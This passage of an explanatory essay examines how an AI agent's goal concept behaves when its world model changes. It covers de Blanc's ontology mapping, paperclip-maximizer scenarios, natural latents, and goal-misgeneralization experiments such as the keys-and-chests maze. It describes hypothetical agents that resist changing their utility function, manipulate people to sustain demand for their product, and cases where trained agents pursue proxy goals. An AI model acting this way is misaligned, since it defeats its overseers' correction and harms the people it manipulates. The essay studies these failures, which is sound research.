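1. Look for a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, and a map ψ that does the reverse.
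2. Choose the maps that let each model imitate the other as closely as possible. This means minimizing

   Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ ψ*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣψ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ),

   where *D* measures how badly the second set of probabilities predicts the first.
3. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to: *U*₁(*j*) = Σᵢ *U*₀(*i*)φᵢⱼ.

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in both sensor terms, which conflicts with the explanation in his text and makes the matrix sizes disagree.)

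In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so *U*₀ is (0, 0, 0, 1). Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. A computer search found these matches:

| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model |
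|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The translated utility is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been to stand in the second cell, the translated utility would have been about (0, 1, 0.5, 0, 0). The middle cell would count as half a success because of the corridor's structure, whether or not the programmers would have agreed.

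This method doesn't settle what happens when paper vanishes. Suppose the agent's model already distinguishes a wire in a world with paper from a wire in a world without it. Losing paper then changes the state but not the model. De Blanc requires identical models to map onto each other exactly, so *U* stays the same, and a wire in a world without paper keeps whatever value the programmers gave it. If they gave it none, the agent has to extend *U* to states it didn't cover, which de Blanc lists as an unsolved problem.

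Suppose instead that the old model has only two states, "clip" and "no clip", and the agent then learns that paper can disappear. If its sensor detects wire, the idle wire matches "clip" and inherits its full value. If its sensor detects whether sheets are held together, the sensor terms favour matching the idle wire to "no clip", which has no value. The result depends partly on the agent's sensor, and not on why people want paperclips.

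A precise material definition doesn't protect a goal from a change of model. The article *ontology identification* describes hypothetical programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei. They build an agent to make diamond, which they define as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the agent can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, it will explain experiments on nuclei by supposing that a giant computer made of such atoms is simulating them. It will then try to make diamond in the universe outside the simulation and ignore the diamond we know.

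The common-sense answer is that the agent should start counting nuclei with six protons as carbon. The article calls this step utility rebinding and gives no formula for it. Even this answer involves a new decision, because the old goal didn't specify whether to count carbon-14, which has six protons but two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. By contrast, this goal would be unaffected if everyone who wears diamonds or cuts with them disappeared.

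Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that if something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should by default value the parts as we valued the whole. Someone who values warmth should go on valuing it after learning that heat is the motion of particles. A paperclip would likewise keep its value if steel turned out to consist of quantum fields. The rule doesn't apply to a world without paper, where a paperclip is made of the same wire as before and has lost only its use.

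### Four scores for one paperclip maker

In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky describes an agent whose utility is linear in the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts. He doesn't define a paperclip, and the agent's utility depends heavily on the definition.

A hypothetical world contains 1,500 small objects and 4,000 sheets of paper, with the sheets fastened in bundles of ten. An agent earns one point per second for each paperclip. "Paperclip" could mean anything with the looped form, anything people made to hold paper, anything holding paper now, or anything that could hold paper if there were any.

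| Objects | Looped form | Made to hold paper | Holding paper now | Could hold paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steel loops made for paper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 200 steel loops made as earrings | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 150 plastic clamps made for paper | 0 | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| 50 clothes pegs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 100 soft lead loops made as decorations | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score with paper** | **1,300** | **1,150** | **400** | **1,400** |
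| **Score after paper vanishes** | **1,300** | **1,150** | **0** | **1,400** |

The loss of paper changes only the score for present use. The other three definitions still differ in which new objects they would count, and this affects what the agent does next. Suppose it can now afford one of these projects:

| Project | Gain by form | Gain by intended function | Gain by present use | Gain by ability |
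|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bend 800 soft lead loops | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bend 500 steel loops | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Mould 900 plastic clamps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Make 5,000 sheets and fasten them in tens | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

An agent that defines paperclips by their shape makes them out of lead, because lead is cheaper in this scenario and the definition gives the agent no reason to pay for steel. Lead paperclips couldn't hold paper even if paper came back. Similarly, some trained agents have kept collecting keys after they had more than they could use.

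An agent that identifies the objects of its goal by what they can do accepts substitutes. It makes plastic clamps, but if prices were different it would make clothes pegs or anything else that grips. It ensures that its products would work, but it has no reason to stop making them when nobody needs them.

For intended function, the table counts only people's purposes, so none of the four projects adds to the score. The agent would protect the 1,150 objects it already has, since they earn points for as long as they last, but it would stop producing more. It could still gain by persuading people to make fasteners in case paper comes back into use. If the agent's own purposes also count, it could make the 900 clamps for that purpose itself and gain 900 points. A programmer who wants production to stop therefore has to specify whose intentions count.

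An agent that defines the objects by their present use makes paper for them to fasten. It could fasten blank sheets in an empty warehouse that nobody will read. If the definition also requires someone to want the sheets kept together, the agent has to provide users too. It might persuade people to keep paper records, pay them to do so, or prevent them from using anything else.

If the agent can't make paper, every project in the table earns zero by present use, so the agent has no reason either to produce or to remain idle. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a sealed archive still holds 10,000 loose sheets. It could fasten them into 1,000 bundles, so searching has an expected gain of 10 points per second, and it would search if it didn't have to give up anything else it values. The diamond maker in the atomic universe behaves similarly when it acts for the sake of worlds it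 considers very unlikely.

All of these choices follow from the definitions, the invented prices and the assumption that the agent maximizes its expected score. Yudkowsky adds that such an agent would seek matter, energy and better technology, because they help with almost any large production target. This also follows from maximizing, but whether training produces agents with goals this simple is an empirical question.

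### Neither kind of concept is safer in general

An agent whose goal refers to what objects are for can have a reason to control the people who use them, even though the idle lead loops might suggest that a goal should take this form. If email reduces the paper in our imaginary world from 4,000 sheets to 1,000, the score for present use falls from 400 to at most 100, while the score for form remains 1,300. This gives an agent that goes by present use a reason to obstruct email that an agent that goes by form doesn't have, although the second agent may want the steel in people's computers.

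The difference is clearer with fire extinguishers. An agent that maximizes the number in use has a reason to start fires. One that maximizes the number of objects with the right form may fill a warehouse with empty red cylinders. One that maximizes the number of objects able to put out fires makes working extinguishers, even if no one ever needs them. This is closest to what people want, at least until the agent has made far too many. A curator of old typewriters, however, would want the agent to preserve the machines that people actually made and used, including those that no longer type.

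Limiting the target doesn't necessarily make the use-based concept safer either. Suppose the paperclip maker only has to maintain a score of 300. If it counts paperclips by their form, its score stays at 400 when paper vanishes, and it can stop. If it counts them by their present use, its score falls from 400 to zero, so it has to restore paper. Both agents would have met the target before paper vanished. Which one is more dangerous depends on the target, the agent's abilities and what happens in the world, as well as on its concept of a paperclip.

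We also can't rely on the agent to correct its own definition. Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximizer wouldn't replace its utility function, because it would expect the change to lead to fewer paperclips. An agent that defines paperclips by their form might fully understand that people wanted them only for holding paper, but it would still judge a proposed change by how many looped wires would result.

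Armstrong proposes keeping several meanings open. In one of his examples, a system learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". It later gains the ability to change the words, and the text no longer matches the expression. The system should then produce candidate goals, one based on faces and another on text, instead of continuing with just one. He adds that unlabelled examples can help it find candidates, because they show which features can occur separately. For the paperclip maker, a wire without paper and a clamp of another shape would be such examples.

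Someone still has to choose among the candidates. The agent could ask its programmers, but *ontology identification* points out that the agent's concept of a programmer may fail in the same way as its other concepts. If paper vanished because people vanished, the agent would have no programmers to ask.

### Natural abstractions

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, this choice may be less arbitrary than it looks. The hypothesis is that many different minds in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts, because some summaries of that environment are much more useful than others. If people and trained models both learn such a concept of paperclips, a goal that mentions paperclips may at least start with the meaning people intended.

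Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a related result. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes. For two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to determine Λ, so *H*(Λ | *X*₁) = *H*(Λ | *X*₂) = 0, where *H* is the remaining uncertainty.

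Temperature approximately meets both conditions in a container of gas that has settled. We can measure it from any sizeable region, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about the details of one region from those of a distant one.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, then Bob's latent determines it. The idea of the proof is that any information shared by *X*₁ and *X*₂ has to pass through Bob's latent, and Alice's latent contains only information available from both.

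The converse also holds. Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent, so Alice can guarantee a translation only if each part determines her latent. Both results still hold approximately when there are small errors. For example, two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin nearly always have the same median, and knowing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's median. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

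Wentworth and Lorell say that we should "intuitively expect" systems with limited capacity to use natural latents, but they don't prove that trained models converge on them. Their theorem also allows Bob's latent to contain much more than Alice's. He might be able to work out her concept of a paperclip from his own and still pursue a goal that doesn't involve it.

Some pairs of observations also have no natural latent, and a natural latent that exists now may disappear. Imagine an office where half the objects are looped wires, which always hold paper, and half are spoons, which never do. Let *X*₁ be an object's shape and size, and *X*₂ its surroundings. Suppose that once we know whether an object is a paperclip or a spoon, its exact size gives no further information about its surroundings. "Paperclip" is then a natural latent, since we can identify a paperclip from either its shape or its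 surroundings.

In that office, a concept based on form and one based on present use are the same latent, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. Once the paper is gone, an object's surroundings no longer show whether it is a wire or a spoon. The uncertainty about its form, given its surroundings, rises from 0 to 1 bit, and redundancy fails. The theorem can therefore guarantee that Alice and Bob understand each other while there is paper, but not that they will agree about an idle wire afterwards.

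### Whether "chair" is like "dog"

A reader's comment on *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post that collects examples for testing this theory, raises a more basic worry about artifacts. Rocking chairs, office chairs, stools and aeroplane seats vary a great deal physically. The reader suggests that they are united by being suitable for one person to sit on, and that this is a different kind of unity from that of dogs or an ideal gas. The post's own list similarly describes balls as "round objects good for throwing", which combines their shape with what they can be used for.

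In *The Function of Structures*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky makes much the same observation and concludes that we need to combine structural and functional descriptions.

The contrast with dogs has some force. Dogs share ancestry, and their fur, bark and genes all provide evidence of it, so different observers can recognize a dog from different features. But a leg might belong to a chair or a table. Whether someone can sit on an object depends on how its parts fit together, and a single part may reveal very little about that. If we take the parts of one chair as our observations, redundancy is likely to fail.

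The best reply is that use leaves a statistical pattern. Because people sit on chairs, most seats are at a convenient height and can bear a person's weight. Chairs stand beside tables and desks, their seats wear down, and people use the same word for them. An observer could learn this pattern from either the furniture or the people around it. "Made for one sitter" might then be close to a natural latent between the furniture and the people, even though the chairs look different. Similarly, people created laws, but an observer can't change them by choosing other concepts, because many people already follow them.

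This reply shows that a functional concept could meet the conditions, but nobody has measured whether "chair" does. Wentworth and Lorell's example of a biased die suggests a test. A single roll reveals little about the bias, but 500 rolls give a good estimate, and so do another 500. A researcher could likewise check whether two large collections of chairs yield the same general facts about height, strength and location. But collecting the chairs requires some initial idea of what counts as one. A clustering program could find the groups without that idea, but its results might depend on which features it measured.

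The pattern can also outlast the use for a while. If people disappeared tomorrow, their chairs would still have seats at about the same height. From the furniture alone, a visitor might work out the size of the missing sitters and form a concept of things made for them. A model that had seen only the same furniture might instead learn the range of shapes and never infer a sitter. Which would happen is conjecture, because the theorem doesn't specify how a learner will extend its concept beyond the observations on which the agents agree.

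Other comments on *A Test Suite for Concepts* suggest that useful concepts depend on an observer's goals, experience and senses. One notes that dogs seem to sort objects more by size and texture than people do. On this view, a scrap dealer and an office worker could both have accurate concepts of the same wire, with the dealer's based on steel and the office worker's on holding paper.

The case of gas offers a partial reply. An observer might care only about where one particle will be in an hour. The observer can't predict that from temperature and pressure, or from anything else ordinary instruments can measure, because collisions soon erase the effect of any such detail. The goal therefore doesn't supply a better summary of the gas than temperature and pressure. The reply is weaker for artifacts, because the wire's steel and its use are both easy to observe and remain informative for years.

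Wentworth and Lorell's conditions don't include goals, but they do involve a choice of observations, since the two agents are assumed to be able to agree on some way of dividing the world into *X*₁ and *X*₂. An agent that compares a wire today with the same wire tomorrow may find that the wire's shape is the natural summary, whether or not anyone has paper. An agent that compares wires with what people do at their desks may find that the natural summary is how the wires are used. An agent's goals can influence which comparison it makes, and in a trained model, so can the data and the tasks its developers chose.

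## Experiments with trained agents whose target loses its use

Researchers have trained agents in small games, then changed the games so that something the agents had learned to collect was no longer useful. The researchers use reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries out actions, the game awards points, and training makes the actions that led to points more likely. After changing the game, they watch what the agent does without further training.

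Some agents stop acting competently after the change, while others still move skilfully but towards the wrong thing. The second outcome is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

### Keys and chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment closest to the paperclip case. An agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up any key it walks onto, and it opens any chest it walks onto while holding a key, which uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

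The agent was a convolutional network that took the game's pixels as input and had no memory of earlier frames. One output, the actor, chose the next move, and another, the critic, estimated the remaining reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorizing a route.

In the test levels, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless. The game shows pictures of collected keys in the top right corner, and occasionally an agent was distracted by these and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them. Langosco and colleagues report that behaviour in their experiments was consistent across ten random seeds.

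In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test levels. An agent with *K* keys and *C* chests can open at most min(*K*, *C*) chests, which is three in both cases. One hypothetical agent values a key at one point if it will open a chest and at zero otherwise, while another values every key at one point.

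| | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |
|---|---|---|
| Most chests an agent can open | 3 | 3 |
| Value of all the keys, if only their use counts | 3 | 3 |
| Value of all the keys, if each counts as such | 3 | 10 |
| Value of a fourth key for its use | There is no fourth key | 0 |
| Value of a fourth key as such | There is no fourth key | 1 |

When chests outnumber keys, both agents have a reason to fetch every key, and their reward doesn't show which is which. The second agent must also open chests to earn any reward, but when chests are plentiful, it will keep coming across them on the way to the next key.

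The second agent might open its chests slightly later, and training does penalize delay. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a reward loses 0.1 percent of its value with each step the agent takes to reach it. A chest opened 50 steps late keeps 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95 percent, of its full value. Training therefore only weakly favored one way of valuing keys over the other.

It may seem odd that an agent would learn to value keys at all when keys never earn points. The critic makes this possible. Roughly speaking, training strengthens an action when

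δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

is positive, where *r* is the reward, γ is the discount factor and *V* is the critic's estimate. Suppose the critic has learned that an agent holding a key will soon open a chest, so its estimate rises from 2.0 to 2.4 when the agent picks one up. Then δ is 0 + 0.999 × 2.4 − 2.0, or about 0.4, and training strengthens the move towards the key although the reward was zero. Langosco and colleagues suggest a similar reason, which is that collecting keys gives the agent more frequent feedback than opening chests.

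A spare key looks the same as any other and could still open a chest if another were left to open. The paperclip in the imaginary office could be defined by its form, intended function, present use or ability. If keys are defined in the same four ways, only present use gives the agent a reason to stop at the third key. The experiment is therefore evidence that these agents did not value keys for their present use. It doesn't show that they valued keys for their appearance, since an agent that wanted things able to open chests would also collect all ten.

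A different game could separate how objects look from what they do by including some that look like keys but open nothing and others that look like spoons but open chests. Agents would need to encounter many such objects in training, since a network without memory can't learn during a test that a particular spoon opens chests.

### Habit, counting or value

The network might collect spare keys out of a simple habit of steering towards anything that looks like a key, without representing what it gains. It might also have learned a fixed order, all keys first and then chests, which does little harm when keys are scarce. Or it might pursue keys only for the sake of chests but be unable to compare the number of keys it holds with the number of chests left. It might also have learned to treat keys as a goal in themselves. Two simple levels would help to separate these explanations.

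| Explanation | Level with keys but no chests | One key in hand, one chest left, one spare key |
|---|---|---|
| Steers towards anything that looks like a key | Goes to the keys | Usually goes to the spare key |
| Collects all keys first, then opens chests | Collects all the keys | Takes the spare key, then opens the chest |
| Wants chests but can't compare large numbers | Ignores the keys | Opens the chest |
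| Values keys themselves | Collects all the keys | Takes the spare key unless the detour costs too much |

Both levels should come from a wider test that also varies the length of the detour. An agent that values keys should skip a key when fetching it would mean missing several chests, while one that follows a fixed order should fetch it anyway.

In the published experiment, the agents navigated new mazes, so they weren't repeating memorized moves, and they made detours, so they weren't just picking up keys that lay in their path. But both observations fit all four rows of the table. Some agents also tried to fetch the pictures of keys in their own inventory, so they probably weren't using those pictures to count the keys they held. This makes poor counting more plausible, but it also fits a habit of approaching anything that looks like a key.

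Langosco and colleagues did develop a way to tell goal-directed behaviour from simpler behaviour. For a path τ through the game, they compare two probabilities:

*p*_agent(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*),  *p*_device(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*).

The agent explanation averages over the possible goals *R* an agent might have, weighted by how plausible each is beforehand. The device explanation does the same for "devices" *d*, simple rules that link what lies directly ahead to a move. Under this definition, goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward in the new environment is low but the agent explanation fits the paths better on average than the device explanation does.

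Langosco and colleagues applied this comparison to paths they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while paths that wandered at random before joining a memorized route had a probability of 0.07. This is close to the test needed to answer the question about habit, but they used it only on the grid and warn that it quickly becomes impractical in larger games. They describe the key collector's goal as gathering as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, by which they mean that this description predicts its behaviour. They do not claim that the network contains such a goal.

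### When the use disappears completely

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a game where an object can lose its use altogether, unlike the keys in the test levels, half of which still opened something. The game has a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Collecting an apple earns one point, and colliding with a monster loses one. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster instead. Shields never earn points, so once the monsters are gone, the agent should ignore shields and collect apples.

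Shah and colleagues trained some agents in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested them for 200 steps. These agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields. They collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained in 200-step episodes, though they still collected some apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced a grid without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained in 200-step episodes. After the last monster was gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

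The agent only has to detect that there are no monsters, so an inability to count is a less likely explanation here. The agents trained for longer also show that a small network can learn to value a shield according to whether it is still useful. The agents trained for 25 steps may have valued shields for their own sake, or they may have valued them as protection and expected more monsters, because they had never seen monsters stay away for long. In the second case, they would still collect shields even if they had a correct idea of what shields are for.

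A behaviour can lose its use, just as an object can. Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know at first. In training, an expert partner visited the spheres in the right order, so following the partner was an efficient way to learn it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated negative rewards, scoring worse than if it had done nothing. Its past rewards were among its observations, so it had evidence that following no longer helped.

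This agent came from earlier research on how agents learn from one another, whereas Shah and colleagues designed most of their other examples to show goal misgeneralization. It is therefore somewhat better evidence that the problem can arise without anyone trying to produce it, though a single case is weak evidence of how often it does.

### Coins, cheese and coloured shapes

The other, better-known games that Langosco and colleagues tested have less to do with use. In CoinRun, the agent has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is always at the far right in training. When the coin is elsewhere in the test levels, the agent generally runs past it to the end of the level. The coin's location has changed, but it is worth as much as before, so it has not lost its use.

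An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the success rate alone is misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that their agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, so any attraction to the coin itself was weak.

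The actor and critic learned different wrong goals. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was highest near the wall at the end of the level and that adding a coin made no clear difference. They then made the wall passable. If the agent had been following the critic, it should have stopped at the wall, but it continued to the right all 114 times it reached it. So even if a critic raised its estimate for a spare key, that would not prove that the actor fetched the key for that reason.

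Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues also tested whether an agent would follow color or shape. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. An earlier version of the work, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), used a yellow gem in training, and the agent later preferred a yellow star to a red gem.

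These agents favoured colour over shape, whereas the vision-language model in the odd-one-out tests favoured shape in sets of three, so the preference evidently varies between systems. Neither result is about use, because in the maze a line and a gem only mark where the reward is.

### Changing the activations tied to the cheese

Watching how an agent behaves can't settle what its network represents. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network has 3.5 million parameters and was trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right.

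Mini and colleagues first studied about 5,000 mazes in which the agent came to a fork between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so its goal was not simply the corner. They could predict its choice with 82.4 percent accuracy from three measures of distance, such as how far the cheese was from the fork. The agent was more likely to choose cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they took path length into account. They conclude that the network has more than one goal and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

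About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that is roughly a map of the maze. Eleven of these channels had high values where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues replaced the values in those eleven with values from another maze, as in the interventions on language models. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's route mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

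The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The method worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Changing all eleven channels helped only slightly, raising a measure of how readily the agent took the path to the chosen square from 0.647 to 0.695 in mazes of 13 by 13 squares. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

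The channels show where a target is, not why the agent goes there. Cheese earns the reward directly, so the network has no further purpose to represent. Keys would be a more informative target. A researcher could look for channels that mark the keys, then compare two pictures that are identical except that one lacks chests. If the activations at the keys fell when the chests were missing, and restoring those activations sent the agent back to the keys, information about the keys' use would be affecting what the agent pursues.

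A follow-up, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, examines an agent that has to collect up to three keys. Strongly negative activations mark places of interest in the maze and become much more positive as the agent collects the objects. The activations therefore track which objects remain. This doesn't yet show that a key's use matters, because a key the agent has already collected is different from one that has nothing to open.

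### Training on levels where the goals differ

If ordinary levels don't distinguish a key's use from the key itself, the obvious remedy is to include some that do. The required share varies widely between games:

| Game | What the added levels do | Share that largely prevented the failure |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Place the coin at random | 2% |
| Cheese on a dish | Separate the cheese from its dish | About 1% |
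| Cheese in the corner | Move the cheese away from the corner | About 10% |
| Keys and chests | Provide more keys than chests | About 10% |

The first result is from Langosco and colleagues, and the other three are from Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Shah and colleagues found that CoinRun agents trained with the coin only in the last fifth of the level learned to seek it wherever it appeared. In the cheese maze, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues found that agents relied partly on location unless the cheese could appear across quite a large region during training.

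Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose the highest possible score in every level is 1, and an agent with the wrong goal earns it in all but a share α of levels. Even if the agent scores zero in those, its average is 1 − α. If training stops once the average is within ε of the best, and α is no greater than ε, training can end with this agent. The theorem doesn't show that it will. A key collector usually opens some chests even when keys are in surplus, so its average falls by less than α, which may be one reason that game needed so many surplus levels.

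An agent can also learn a wrong goal before it learns the right one. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the maze in the rest. The agent first moved up and left, then learned to head for the top left region and pass through the cheese if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. Stopping training in the second phase would have left the agent with the wrong goal, even though the training levels were varied.

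Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to get more out of rare levels by choosing them for regret, which is the difference between the best possible score and the agent's own:

*G*(π; θ) = max *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ),

where π is the agent's way of acting, θ is the level, and the maximum is over all possible ways of acting π′. If a key collector opens all three chests it can in an ordinary level, its regret is zero, ignoring delay. If it opens only one of three when keys are in surplus, its regret is two. A program that looks for high regret will therefore keep returning to the surplus levels until the agent learns to leave spare keys alone. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training keeps the agent's worst regret within ε of the minimum, the agent will score within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels.

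In practice, the program has to estimate the best possible score. One version used the highest score the agent had ever achieved in the level, which could be too low in the keys and chests game. If the agent had never opened more than one chest in a level, the estimated regret was zero and the level looked solved. With this estimate, the more flexible of the two programs for choosing levels did worse than ordinary training. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated the best score exactly, the same program prevented the failure in all three of their games, even when only one original level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

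Agents can sometimes keep learning in the changed game even when it no longer provides rewards. *CoinRun* also describes an agent based on concept extrapolation, the approach Armstrong favours. It continued learning in levels with the coin in new places by using its own estimate of the reward. Unlike the ordinary agent, it went back for a coin it had missed.

Learning after the change also carries a risk. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earned points for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. As the agent became skilled, it cut down nearly all of them, and it took a long time to learn to chop sustainably. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent cut down every tree and could not recover.

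Somebody still has to choose what counts as success, as with Armstrong's candidate goals. In keys and chests, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, so levels with surplus keys taught it not to collect keys for their own sake. A programmer who trained a paperclip maker in simulated offices without paper would have to decide whether a wire with no paper to hold earns a point.

More varied training may also have a drawback. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that it makes agents more likely to seek reward itself, because a habit such as collecting keys helps in one game, while thinking about what earns reward helps in all of them. In the model, enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it is very rare at the start. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, and a toy model can't show how strong the effect is in real training. The possibility still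 makes a successful test harder to interpret, because an agent that seeks reward would leave spare keys alone, just as one that cares about opening chests would.

### How far small networks inform us about large models

The agents in these games learned only from points and from pixels or grids. The key collector had no training text saying that keys open locks, and its network had no memory of the previous frame. A large language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what keys are for, can compare ten keys with three chests, and can follow an instruction to stop when the chests are open. Poor counting is therefore a much less likely explanation for surplus collecting in a large model. A fixed habit or a learned value for the object is harder to rule out, because a model's knowledge of what an object is for may not determine what it pursues.

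Shah and colleagues found a simple version of this in Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind described in 2021. They asked it to evaluate expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6 and gave it ten examples, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask for. With one or three unknowns, it usually asked the right questions. With no unknowns, it asked a needless question, such as "What's 6?", before giving the answer, although the instructions said to provide the value once all the variables were known.

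Gopher produced the question even though it was no longer useful. But Gopher was copying a pattern from ten examples in its prompt, and nobody had trained it to value questions. It is also an old model, so the result is weak evidence about whether current models would make the same mistake. The result does show that a model with many more parameters than a maze network can still make this kind of error.

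The theorem about rare levels applies more directly to large models because it doesn't depend on network size. If a means and its end almost always occur together in training, a system can score nearly as well by pursuing the means as by pursuing the end. Better training can reduce ε, the shortfall in score that goes unnoticed, but some situations may still be too rare to affect the score noticeably. The theorem doesn't show how often large models end up with the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues point out that many of their examples can't show this either, because they designed those examples to produce the failure.

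A language-model agent could play a version of keys and chests set in an office. Over many tasks, it would earn reward for emptying lockers, each of which needs a key from the front desk. The researcher would then give it a task in which most of the lockers are already empty, and record how many keys it requests. The instructions would have to mention emptying the lockers, since an agent told only to collect keys would be obeying if it took them all. The researcher could also ask the agent beforehand how many keys it needs. If it answered "two" and then requested ten, poor counting or ignorance of what keys are for would not explain the extra requests well.
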